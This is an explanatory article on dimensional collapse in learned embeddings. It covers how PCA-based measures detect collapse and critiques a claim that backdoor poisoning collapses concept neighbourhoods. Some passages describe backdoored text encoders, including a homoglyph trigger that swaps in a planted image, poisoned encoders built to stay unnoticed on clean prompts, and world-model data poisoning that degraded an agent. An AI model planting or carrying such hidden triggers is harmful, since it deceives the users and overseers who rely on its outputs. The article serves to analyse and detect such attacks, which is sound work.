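# Dimensional collapse in learned embeddings: what it is, how PCA detects it, and whether poisoning causes it

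## What does it mean for embeddings to lose dimensions?

Dimensional collapse occurs when the vectors a neural network produces for its inputs still differ from one another, but nearly all of their variation lies along far fewer directions than the space has. For example, a network with a 128-dimensional output might produce vectors that vary almost entirely along 40 directions. Machine-learning researchers named the condition in 2021, describing it as a side effect of ordinary training. More recently, Chen and Zhu (2026) argue in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* that an attacker who tampers with a network causes collapse by squeezing the concepts near the attack's target into a "narrow, linear manifold". Whether they are right depends partly on what "collapse" means, because the word is used for several conditions that do not imply one another.

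### Encoders, embeddings and distance

An encoder is a network that maps an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's embedding. The embedding is a point in a space with one axis per number, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A single axis usually has no meaning that a person could name; the useful information is in the positions of embeddings relative to each other. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If similar inputs have nearby embeddings, an image search can embed a query and return the nearest photographs, and a classifier can separate cats from dogs with a flat boundary.

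Nothing in the architecture of a network guarantees that provision. Training has to bring it about, and contrastive learning does so directly. In the SimCLR method, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the computer makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. Such alteration is called augmentation. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs. For copies i and j of one image, with embeddings z, the training loss is

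loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the positive pair moves together and the negatives move away. With 8,192 images in a batch, each positive pair competes against 16,382 negatives. Nobody has to label anything, but the choice of augmentation settles what counts as "similar". Chen and colleagues suspected that cropping alone leaves a shortcut, since most patches of one photograph share a colour distribution and a network can match them by colour without looking at the object. Hence the colour distortion.

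The same method works across media. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has one encoder for images and one for text. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that, in a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong pairings, so a caption ends up near the pictures it fits.

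*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) shows that the contrastive loss splits into two terms as the number of negatives grows without limit. The alignment term is smallest when positive pairs have identical embeddings. The uniformity term is smallest when the embeddings, scaled to length 1, spread evenly over the whole sphere, if an encoder can achieve this. No encoder can if the data has fewer degrees of freedom than the sphere. Still, an even spread uses every direction, so in theory contrastive training should work against dimensional collapse.

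### A point, a sheet and a smaller ball

Suppose an encoder's embeddings are points filling a three-dimensional ball. In complete collapse, all the points move to one spot, so the encoder gives every input the same embedding. In dimensional collapse, the ball flattens into a sheet, or further into a line. The points on the sheet remain distinct and may spread as widely as they did in the ball, but they no longer differ in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. Uniform shrinking reduces every distance by the same factor, so each point keeps the same neighbours. Scaling the embeddings back up reverses uniform shrinking but can't restore a lost dimension.

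Shrinking and flattening are easy to confuse when a study reports only a single number. *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities* (2026), for example, uses a "collapse ratio" and treats any value below 1 as collapse. A ratio of 0.2 means that the average scale per axis is a fifth as large, so a cloud that shrank evenly to a fifth of its size would score 0.2 without losing any dimensions.

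Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning*, define dimensional collapse strictly: the embeddings span only a proper subspace of the available space, so their matrix has low rank. Real embeddings seldom meet that standard exactly, because a trace of noise along an axis is enough to restore full rank. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) therefore uses the term "soft collapse" for embeddings that are formally full-rank but effectively low-dimensional. In practice, collapse is a matter of how unevenly the variance is spread across directions. The standard way to measure this is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance.

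The name "dimensional collapse" goes back to Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained image encoders on positive pairs alone, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first had the network output two numbers per image and plotted them. With no added constraint, every image landed on the same point. When they forced each axis to keep a fixed variance, the images spread out, but only along a line. When they also forced the axes to be uncorrelated, the images filled the plane. They then repeated the comparison with 128 numbers per image.

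| What training enforced | Accuracy, 2 outputs | Accuracy, 128 outputs | Average standard deviation per axis (128) | Average correlation strength between axes (128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (complete collapse) | 28.56% | 35.44% | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Variance (dimensional collapse) | 69.52% | 70.85% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Variance and no correlation | 72.45% | 84.41% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is measured with a linear classifier trained on the learned representation. In the middle row, each of the 128 axes has a healthy variance, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, but a correlation strength of 0.99 means that the network outputs almost the same number 128 times. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes dimensional collapse as this kind of redundancy between dimensions. The accuracies are weaker evidence than the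 geometry because the added constraints change the whole course of training as well as the final shape of the embedding cloud.

Embeddings can lose dimensions even when training includes negative pairs, which Hua and colleagues had left out. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They then computed the covariance matrix of the 128-number embeddings of ImageNet's validation images, which records how every pair of axes varies together. Some of the matrix's singular values, which give the variance along its principal directions, had dropped to zero. The embeddings came from SimCLR's projection head, a small extra network that sits behind the encoder during training and that users discard afterwards, so the vectors people actually use may have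 lost fewer dimensions.

Later papers have applied the term to other kinds of models. Sun and colleagues used it for graph neural networks, *From Feature Interaction to Feature Generation* (2025) for click-prediction models, and *Learning to Compress* (2025) for text embeddings made with large language models.

### Anisotropy and low rank

The related term "isotropic" also causes confusion. A cloud of points is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, and anisotropic otherwise. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a line, a disk and a ball in three-dimensional space. Its score runs from 0 for the line to 1 for the ball, with the disk at 0.5. The line and the disk are both low-rank and anisotropic. Every low-rank cloud is anisotropic, because a cloud with no variance in some direction cannot have equal variance in every direction.

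Variance can be concentrated along one axis without the embeddings losing a dimension. Rudman and colleagues also draw two-dimensional clouds whose variance is 1 along one axis and 1, 3 or 75 along the other. All of them have full rank because they use both dimensions. In the most stretched cloud, the long axis carries 75/76 of the variance, about 99%. Whether that counts as "collapsed" depends on the threshold, but the short axis still holds information. A cloud can reach this state by stretching along one axis or by thinning along the other.

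Some authors instead use "anisotropy" to mean that all embeddings point in roughly the same direction. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) recounts that Kawin Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that randomly chosen activations of the language models BERT and GPT-2 had average cosine similarities approaching 1, and the idea that embeddings occupy a "narrow cone" became common. However, average cosine similarity depends heavily on where the cloud of embeddings sits. If the cloud is a perfect ball far from the origin, the cosines are near 1 even though the variance is equal in all directions. Subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine to about 0, whatever the shape of the cloud. The offset in real models can be large. In GPT-2 embeddings, Rudman and colleagues found entries of the mean vector ranging from −32.36 to 198.19. Recent papers increasingly report both cosine similarity and a measure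 of spread. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) gives cosine similarity and IsoScore side by side, and *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) pairs cosine statistics with effective rank, an estimate of the number of directions in real use, to distinguish a loss of dimensions from a change of scale. It is safer to reserve "anisotropy" for unequal spread and to call the tendency to point the same way a "shared mean direction".

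### Text encoders in image generators, and tampering with them

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A conditioning encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide the image network at each step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the basis for Stable Diffusion, uses cross-attention for this. The network computes a query for each part of the unfinished image, compares it with keys derived from the text vectors, and uses the results to weight a mixture of values derived from the same vectors. The image network receives the prompt only through these vectors, so the picture can't reflect a distinction that the encoder doesn't capture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder; later systems, according to *i1* (2026), moved to the T5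 family and then to large language and vision-language models. These encoders output a sequence of vectors, one per piece of text, so studying "the embedding of a prompt" first requires choosing how to turn that sequence into one vector.

Poisoning means altering a model's training data or weights so that the model learns what an attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted this way, and the trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. In one example from *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), the trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks exactly like the Latin letter. When the prompt contains this letter, a request for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The attacker wants the poisoned encoder to match the clean one as closely as possible on prompts without the trigger, so that nobody notices the backdoor.

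### Three objects that can be low-rank

Chen and Zhu dispute that the match is close for prompts related to the attacker's target. Assessing their claims about geometry requires knowing which set of vectors is supposed to have lost dimensions. There are three candidates. The whole cloud is the embeddings of a broad sample of inputs. A semantic neighbourhood is the embeddings of inputs close in meaning to a chosen one, such as prompts that ask for black-and-white photographs. The drift is the poisoned encoder's embedding of each input minus the clean encoder's embedding of the same input. Much of the confusion about collapse and poisoning comes from measuring one of these sets and drawing a conclusion about another.

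A neighbourhood could flatten completely while the spectrum of the whole cloud barely changed, because a neighbourhood makes up a tiny share of a broad sample. A neighbourhood also has few dimensions in any encoder, because its members differ in few respects. In one of Chen and Zhu's style neighbourhoods, the prompts share a subject and differ in which of six descriptors they use, such as "grayscale photo" or "monochrome photo". Without the optional random suffixes, this gives six points, which can vary along at most five directions. A low dimension therefore means little until one compares it with the dimension of the same neighbourhood in the clean encoder.

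Drift is even further removed from dimensional collapse, because it describes how embeddings move, not where they are. If poisoning moved every prompt in a neighbourhood by the same vector, the drift would occupy a single direction and the neighbourhood would keep its exact shape. For text encoders, Chen and Zhu measured how far the drift of neighbouring prompts, relative to the drift of a central one, concentrates on two axes. They found more concentration near the target than among unrelated prompts. That result concerns only drift, but for a contrastive image encoder they plotted the embeddings themselves and reported "a distinct dimensional collapse" of the target's semantic neighbours. They treat the two findings as one signature of a common mechanism.

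Simple algebra shows how far apart the two are. Subtract the averages, and the poisoned neighbourhood P equals the clean neighbourhood C plus the drift D. Ranks then obey

rank(P) ≥ rank(C) − rank(D)

Suppose the clean neighbourhood varies along 20 directions and the drift along 2. The poisoned neighbourhood must still vary along at least 18. To flatten it to a line, the drift would have to cancel the variation along all but one direction, so it would need at least 19 directions of its own. A low-rank drift can much more easily stretch the neighbourhood. If it pushes neighbours by different amounts along one direction, that direction's share of the total variance goes up, and a plot shows a thin streak even though the spread along the other axes is unchanged. Measured drift is only approximately low-rank, and the small remainder of a very large drift could cancel some of the clean variation,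 so this bound does not rule out collapse in practice. Still, drift strongly concentrated in a few directions is not by itself evidence that the concepts around a target have lost dimensions.

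## How does PCA show that variance has concentrated on a few axes?

The 128-output experiment by Hua and colleagues showed that checking an encoder's own axes one at a time can miss a collapse. PCA avoids this problem by rotating the axes to line up with the directions in which the data varies most. If the old axes are redundant, some of the new axes will have almost no variance.

### From embeddings to a spectrum

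The procedure starts with N inputs, which the encoder turns into N embeddings of d numbers each. Subtracting the mean embedding z̄ from every one of them moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. The centred embeddings then give the covariance matrix:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

Jing and colleagues used this formula in their analysis of SimCLR. C is a d × d matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances along the encoder's own axes.

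The variance of the embeddings along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, where C is their covariance matrix. PCA finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until it has d directions. These directions are eigenvectors of C, which C scales without turning, so Cv = λv. Substituting this into vᵀCv gives λ, so each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues, ordered from largest (λ₁) to smallest (λ_d), make up the spectrum. Their sum always equals the sum of the original variances, because PCA rotates the axes and so only redistributes variance among them (Del Giudice, 2020, *Effective Dimensionality*).

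If two axes each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1 + r and 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.99 gives 1.99 and 0.01. If every pair of 128 such axes had a correlation of 0.99, the first principal axis would have an eigenvalue of 126.73, which is 99% of the total variance, and the other 127 would have eigenvalues of 0.01 each.

Programs often skip the covariance matrix and compute the singular values of the centred embedding matrix, which has one embedding per row. The two sets of numbers are related by

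λₖ = σₖ² / N

so an eigenvalue is a variance and a singular value is proportional to a standard deviation. Jing and colleagues call the numbers in their plot "singular values", but they take them from the covariance matrix, whose singular values and eigenvalues are the same thing. A reader therefore has to check which matrix the singular values belong to.

The last step is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, an axis with a thousandth of the largest variance and one with a billionth would both appear to sit at zero, though they are six powers of ten apart. The curve is flat or gently sloping if the cloud uses its whole space. If the cloud has collapsed, the curve drops sharply, and the axes after the drop contain only rounding error or noise. The SimCLR spectrum that Jing and colleagues plotted has such a drop. Many spectra slope steeply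 with no obvious point at which the used axes end, so researchers use summary numbers instead.

### Reducing a spectrum to one number

All the usual summaries start by dividing each eigenvalue by the total, which gives the share of variance on each axis:

pₖ = λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ

The simplest summary is the explained variance ratio, the combined share of the k largest axes:

EVR@k = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

EVR@k, the share of variance on the top k axes, is easy to explain, but its meaning depends on k and on the total number of axes, d. Its minimum is k/d, which occurs when variance is spread evenly across all axes. An EVR@2 of 50% is therefore the minimum in four dimensions, but it would be a heavy concentration in 768 dimensions, where the minimum is about 0.3%. EVR@k also does not show how the variance is divided among the top k axes.

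The participation ratio takes the whole spectrum into account:

PR = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ² = 1 / Σₖ pₖ²

The participation ratio is one divided by the sum of the squares of each axis's share of the variance. That sum is the probability of picking the same axis in two random draws, where each axis's chance of being drawn equals its share. If n axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that lowering one of those n variances a little gives a value between n − 1 and n, which makes the ratio a "softer" version of rank that never exceeds the true rank.

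Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure built on entropy instead. They worked in signal processing, where some methods tune parameters until a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank is a whole number, so standard optimisation methods can't reduce it gradually. For the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, their formula is

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. It is zero if one axis has all the variance and log n if n axes share it equally. Taking the exponential turns these values into 1 and n, the number of axes in each case. The effective rank therefore lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and rotating the cloud doesn't change it.

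Roy and Vetterli use a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell to explain what a fractional effective rank means. Given R independent random vectors with M components each, multiplying one component from each vector in every possible combination gives M^R products. When R is large, far fewer than M^R coefficients along the principal axes are enough to reproduce all of these products with negligible error. The required number grows like the effective rank raised to the power R, so the effective rank is, in this averaged sense, the number of coefficients needed per vector.

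*BenchScope* (2026), which estimates how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, notes that the participation ratio, like the effective rank, is the exponential of an entropy, in this case the Rényi entropy of order 2. The participation ratio is therefore never larger than the effective rank of the same spectrum, and it responds more strongly to a dominant axis.

RankMe, the version most common in work on self-supervised training, comes from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*. They wanted to judge encoders without labelled data. Counting the nonzero singular values was no use to them, because rounding error alone can change the count. They applied Roy and Vetterli's formula to the embedding matrix Z itself:

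RankMe(Z) = exp(−Σₖ qₖ log qₖ), with qₖ = σₖ(Z) / Σⱼ σⱼ(Z) + ε

The constant ε, typically 10⁻⁷, keeps the logarithm finite. This formula uses singular values instead of the eigenvalues used in the effective rank above, and it does not subtract the mean. Garrido and colleagues computed it from 25,600 embeddings and advised using it only to compare runs of the same training method.

### An example on four axes

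The table compares two clouds of embeddings in four dimensions, both with a total variance of 4. In the spread cloud, the variances along the principal axes are 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. In the concentrated cloud, they are 3.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The last column repeats the spread cloud with every variance divided by ten.

| Measure | Spread | Concentrated | Spread, divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
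| Total variance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| EVR@1 | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| EVR@2 | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Participation ratio | 3.94 | 1.23 | 3.94 |
| Effective rank (eigenvalues) | 3.97 | 1.54 | 3.97 |
| Effective rank (singular values) | 3.99 | 2.85 | 3.99 |

For the concentrated cloud, the four axes' shares of the variance are 0.9, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025. The squares of the shares add up to 0.814, so the participation ratio is 1/0.814, or 1.23. The entropy of the shares is 0.429, so the effective rank is exp(0.429), or 1.54. The effective rank is higher because entropy gives more weight to the three small axes than squaring does.

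All four axes of the cloud still have some variance, so neither number means that it has lost two or three of them. An effective dimension is the number of equally long axes that would give the same score, and it does not describe the cloud's shape. Del Giudice gives the example of a three-dimensional ellipsoid whose effective dimension is exactly 2. It is long in one direction and narrow in the other two, so it looks nothing like a flat disc.

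Two clouds can have the same EVR@2 but different shapes. A cloud with variances of 1.9, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has an EVR@2 of 95%, the same as the concentrated cloud, but its effective rank is 2.44 instead of 1.54. Its points lie close to a plane, while those of the concentrated cloud lie close to a line.

None of these measures detects uniform shrinking, as the last column shows. Dividing the variances by ten pulls every pair of points closer together by a factor of about 3.2, but the measures stay the same because they depend only on shares of the total. A study that reports only an effective rank can therefore miss a cloud that is shrinking towards a single point. Even complete collapse can produce a high effective rank if the remaining variation is noise of similar size in every direction. A study also needs to report the total variance or show an unnormalised log plot, where uniform shrinking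 lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

A high effective rank can accompany a failed model in practice too. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, a text encoder with 1,024-dimensional outputs became unstable during training. Its effective rank then fell to 1.57 on held-out text but rose to between 494 and 545 on the training text. The paper attributes the rise to overfitting to noise. Effective rank alone can't distinguish widely spread noise from widely spread useful information.

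### One name, several formulas

The bottom two rows of the table use the same embeddings and the same entropy formula, but one computes the shares from eigenvalues and the other from singular values. The concentrated cloud scores 1.54 with eigenvalues and 2.85 with singular values. The singular values of the centred embedding matrix are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the score from singular values is always at least as high.

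These measures can differ greatly in higher dimensions. If one of 101 axes has half of the variance and the other hundred share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4, the effective rank from eigenvalues is 20, and the effective rank from singular values is 89. Depending on the measure, one could describe the same cloud as severely collapsed or as spread across nearly all its dimensions.

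Recent papers calculate "effective rank" differently. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models*, centre the embeddings, square the singular values and then take the entropy, which amounts to using eigenvalues. *Drive vs. Decay* leaves the singular values unsquared. Yan and colleagues report an effective rank of 65.32 for the embeddings of drug-like molecules from an existing encoder, UniMol, and take it as a sign of limited dimensionality. The unsquared formula would have given a higher figure for the same molecules, so 65.32 can't be meaningfully compared with a figure from *Drive vs. Decay*.

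Both conventions can be traced to Roy and Vetterli, who defined the effective rank for any matrix. Applying the formula to a covariance matrix gives the eigenvalue version, and applying it to the embedding matrix gives the singular-value version. Their interpretation supports using eigenvalues if the question is how many directions the embeddings use, because their argument about significant coefficients concerns random vectors whose variances are the numbers in the formula. The singular-value version is still a legitimate index and is more sensitive to weak axes, but it should be labelled as the singular-value version.

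The names also overlap. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio, so by its definition the concentrated cloud's effective rank would be 1.23 instead of 1.54. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) computes a participation ratio from the singular values of a cross-covariance matrix, which records how the outputs of two encoders vary together. These singular values are already on the scale of variances, so they correspond to the eigenvalues of an ordinary covariance matrix.

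Centring also affects the effective rank. Suppose the spread cloud moves a distance of 6 along its first principal axis. Its shape has not changed, and a centred calculation still gives an effective rank of 3.97. Without centring, the squared distance of the mean from the origin adds to the first eigenvalue, raising it from 1.2 to 37.2, and the effective rank drops to 1.39. When calculated from singular values instead, the effective rank drops from 3.99 to 2.67. The offset can have a similar effect in real embeddings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines how varied language models' answers are, centres the embeddings for its main results. Its comparisons came out the same way without centring, but the values were smaller because the mean direction dominated the spectrum.

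This matters for any study that interprets a low RankMe score as collapse. *Mind the Gap* (2026) does so for encoders of microscope images, using RankMe on 10,000 image patches at each magnification. The scores fell as the magnification moved further from the one used in training. The encoder may use fewer directions for unfamiliar magnifications, or patches at those magnifications may share a stronger mean direction. The RankMe formula alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

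*LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of video and multimodal models, reports both kinds of number. Its RankMe uses the raw embeddings and unsquared singular values. Its "covariance effective rank" uses squared singular values after centring and standardising (dividing the values on each of the encoder's axes by their standard deviation). Standardising can erase a collapse. If the concentrated cloud's principal axes coincide with the encoder's axes, standardising sets all four variances to 1 and the effective rank becomes 4.

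The result is different if the concentration comes from correlation. Roy and Vetterli give an example with four variables of variance 1, each with a correlation of ρ with two of the others and ρ² with the third. At ρ = 0.9 the eigenvalues are 3.61, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.01, almost the same as in the concentrated cloud, and the effective rank is 1.49. Standardising changes nothing here, because the variances are already equal. A standardised effective rank therefore detects redundant axes well but does not detect axes that have merely shrunk.

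Finally, researchers have to choose which vectors go into the matrix. *RankUp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an advertising recommender that represents each case as a set of vectors called tokens. It computes an effective rank for each case from that case's tokens, then averages over cases. The same calculation on a text encoder would measure how much the vectors within one prompt differ, not how much prompts differ from each other.

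Averaging effective rank over groups can also give a different answer from computing it on the pooled embeddings. If the embeddings in each of two semantic neighbourhoods lie along a line, and the two lines are at right angles, the average effective rank is 1, but the pooled embeddings vary along at least two directions.

### What mean cosine similarity adds

Subtracting the mean is the right first step for studying the shape of a cloud, but it discards the cloud's position. Mean pairwise cosine similarity puts some of that information back. It is the average cosine over all pairs of uncentred embeddings:

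mean cosine = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

If the embeddings have similar lengths, this is roughly

‖z̄‖² / (‖z̄‖² + total variance)

because the product of two independent embeddings averages ‖z̄‖², while the squared length of one embedding averages the whole denominator. Moving the spread cloud a distance of 6 from the origin raises its mean cosine from about 0 to about 36/40, or 0.9, while the centred spectrum shows no trace of the shared mean direction.

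The mean cosine can also rise when the total variance shrinks. If the mean stays at a distance of 6 and the total variance falls from 4 to 0.4, the mean cosine rises from about 0.90 to 0.99, while the participation ratio and effective rank stay the same. This is a practical problem for a system that compares embeddings by cosine similarity, because related and unrelated items both score close to 1.

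A low mean cosine doesn't rule out dimensional collapse. Even if all the embeddings lie on one line through the origin, with half on each side, their mean cosine is about 0. The spread of the cosines is more informative. If the embeddings are centred on the origin with equal variance in m directions, the standard deviation of the cosines is about 1/√m, so a drop from 128 directions to 40 would raise it from about 0.09 to 0.16 without changing the mean.

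*The JEPA Paradox in Language* tracks the effective rank along with the mean, 95th percentile and standard deviation of the cosines. It treats a rising mean and a shrinking standard deviation as signs of collapse, which fits embeddings that are converging on one shared direction. If the embeddings instead flattened around the origin, the standard deviation would grow, and a falling effective rank would be the clearer sign.

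## When does PCA give a wrong picture of collapse?

Collapse is a property of the encoder, but PCA only describes a sample of the embeddings it produced. The effective rank can be low because the sample had too few prompts, the embeddings weren't centred, or one coordinate was much larger than the others. It can also be high even when the embeddings have lost a lot of information.

### Too few points

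Ten embeddings can vary along at most nine directions after centring, even in a space with 768 dimensions. If a researcher compares M neighbours with a central prompt (the anchor), the M difference vectors span at most M directions. The minimum EVR@2, the share of variance on the two largest axes, is therefore 2/9 (22%) for ten centred embeddings and 2/49 (4%) for 50. Comparing ten neighbours of an attack's target with 50 unrelated prompts could show a fivefold difference in concentration that the attack didn't cause.

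Having more embeddings than dimensions doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the true variance is the same, v, along all d axes. In a sample of N embeddings, some directions vary more than others by chance, and PCA picks out exactly those directions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, warns that the sample covariance matrix may not approach the true one when the dimension and the sample size are comparable. The Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967 gives the size of the error. For normally distributed data with large d and N, as *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) explains, the nonzero sample eigenvalues spread over the range

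v(1 − √(d/N))² to v(1 + √(d/N))²

If d is larger than N, a fraction 1 − N/d of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The table shows the law's predictions for a round cloud in 768 dimensions with a true variance of 1 on every axis.

| Embeddings | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Axes with no variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 576 | 154 |
| 768 | near 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 384 |
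| 3,072 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 614 |
| 76,800 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0 | 760 |

Even with four embeddings per dimension, the largest eigenvalue is nine times the smallest. The statisticians Johnstone and Paul call this "eigenvalue spreading", according to *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026).

The participation ratios in the table follow a simple rule. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives an approximation with one term for the number of inputs and another for the number of coordinates observed. Researchers who study an encoder see all its coordinates, so only the first term matters:

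1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/N + 1/(true ratio)

A neighbourhood with a true ratio of 50 would have a measured ratio of about 14 with 20 prompts and 40 with 200. Using the same number of prompts in every group removes this false difference, but using too few can hide a real difference. With 20 prompts each, neighbourhoods with true ratios of 50 and 200 would have measured ratios of about 14 and 18.

The same paper offers a corrected estimator, which leaves out the terms that multiply an embedding by itself. In a test on the language model Llama 3, with about 48 sentences per language and 4,096-dimensional vectors, the uncorrected ratio was much too low, but it rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. Small matched samples can therefore support a comparison even when the individual numbers are wrong.

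### A shared mean

The shared mean that dominates an uncentred spectrum can be much larger than the spread of the cloud. *SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied encoders for world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Differences between inputs accounted for about 0.01% of the embeddings' energy (their average squared distance from the origin) at the start of training and 3–5% after one epoch. The rest came from a component that all inputs shared. An uncentred PCA of the later embeddings would put at least 95% of the energy on one axis, although the differences between inputs had an effective rank of about 15.

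In this case the shared component was also a real defect. When the researchers added a training term that restored the differences between inputs, the share of runs that collapsed fell from 50% to 0% over ten random seeds. A study that centres its embeddings should therefore report how much energy the centring removed.

Subtracting an anchor is not a substitute for subtracting the group's own mean. Suppose that ten neighbours and an anchor are all independent random noise in a space with very many dimensions. Each difference vector contains the neighbour's noise minus the anchor's, so all ten share the anchor's contribution. Without further centring, one axis receives a share of

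(M + 1) / 2M

which is 55% for M = 10, and EVR@2 is 60%. The data has no structure at all. Subtracting the mean of the ten differences cancels the anchor completely, and EVR@2 falls to about 22%, the minimum for ten points. Centring a neighbourhood on the mean of a whole corpus causes a similar error, because the distance between the two means becomes an axis.

### A few oversized coordinates

Centring removes a coordinate's mean but leaves its variance. If 767 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 50, that one coordinate accounts for 77% of the total variance. The participation ratio is then 1.7, even though the variance of the other 767 coordinates hasn't shrunk.

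Some older language models had coordinates of this kind. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each of 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for about 99% of it. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180.0, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

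A constant offset would raise every cosine without changing which pairs were most similar, so Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the largest coordinate and recomputed the similarities. In BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. But when they set coordinates to zero one at a time, the coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

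These figures may not carry over to current encoders, but the problem is easy to check for. If nearly all the weight of a leading principal axis falls on one coordinate, the researcher can repeat the analysis without that coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the coordinates. Standardising can erase a collapse, so a researcher comparing two encoders should divide both sets of embeddings by the clean encoder's standard deviations. A coordinate that shrank during poisoning will then still look smaller.

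### Plots of two axes

A scatter plot of the two leading axes leaves out all the others. Suppose two axes have a variance of 4 each and a hundred more have 0.08 each. The plot shows half of the total variance, and it would look the same if the hundred smaller axes had no variance.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. They altered part of the data for fine-tuning a world model that controls a simulated walking humanoid, then plotted 500 altered vectors, each with 512 dimensions, alongside the originals on two principal axes. The two sets largely overlapped, which the paper cautions is not "proof of indistinguishability". In a test with the same attack settings, poisoning cut the agent's average score from 866 to 521, though scores varied widely between episodes. A plot that seems to show a collapse needs the same caution,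 because stretching can produce the same picture.

Two plots are even harder to compare if each encoder has its own axes. The sign of a principal axis is arbitrary, and *Benchmarking principal component analysis for large-scale single-cell RNA-sequencing* notes that different programs may return opposite directions. One plot can therefore be a mirror image of the other. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) explains that when several eigenvalues are similar, a sample may not be enough to tell their axes apart. The axes can then rotate or change places from one sample to the next.

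Even a clearly dominant axis may point in the wrong direction. For one strong direction in otherwise uniform noise, *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a large-sample formula for the angle between the fitted axis and the true one:

cos²(angle) = (ω² − c) / (ω² + cω)

Here c is d/N, and ω is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise on each axis. If ω² is less than c, the cosine is zero. With 192 embeddings in 768 dimensions, c is 4. If the signal then has five times the variance of the noise, the angle between the fitted axis and the true direction is about 47 degrees. If it has twice the variance, the angle is 90 degrees, so the fitted axis gives no information about the true direction.

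It is better to fit one set of axes to equal-sized samples from both encoders. Hu and colleagues fitted theirs to pooled data for this reason. Each encoder's embeddings need to be centred separately first, or the leading shared axis may just show the distance between their means. Axes fitted only to the clean embeddings would favour the clean encoder, because they would capture as much of its variance as possible.

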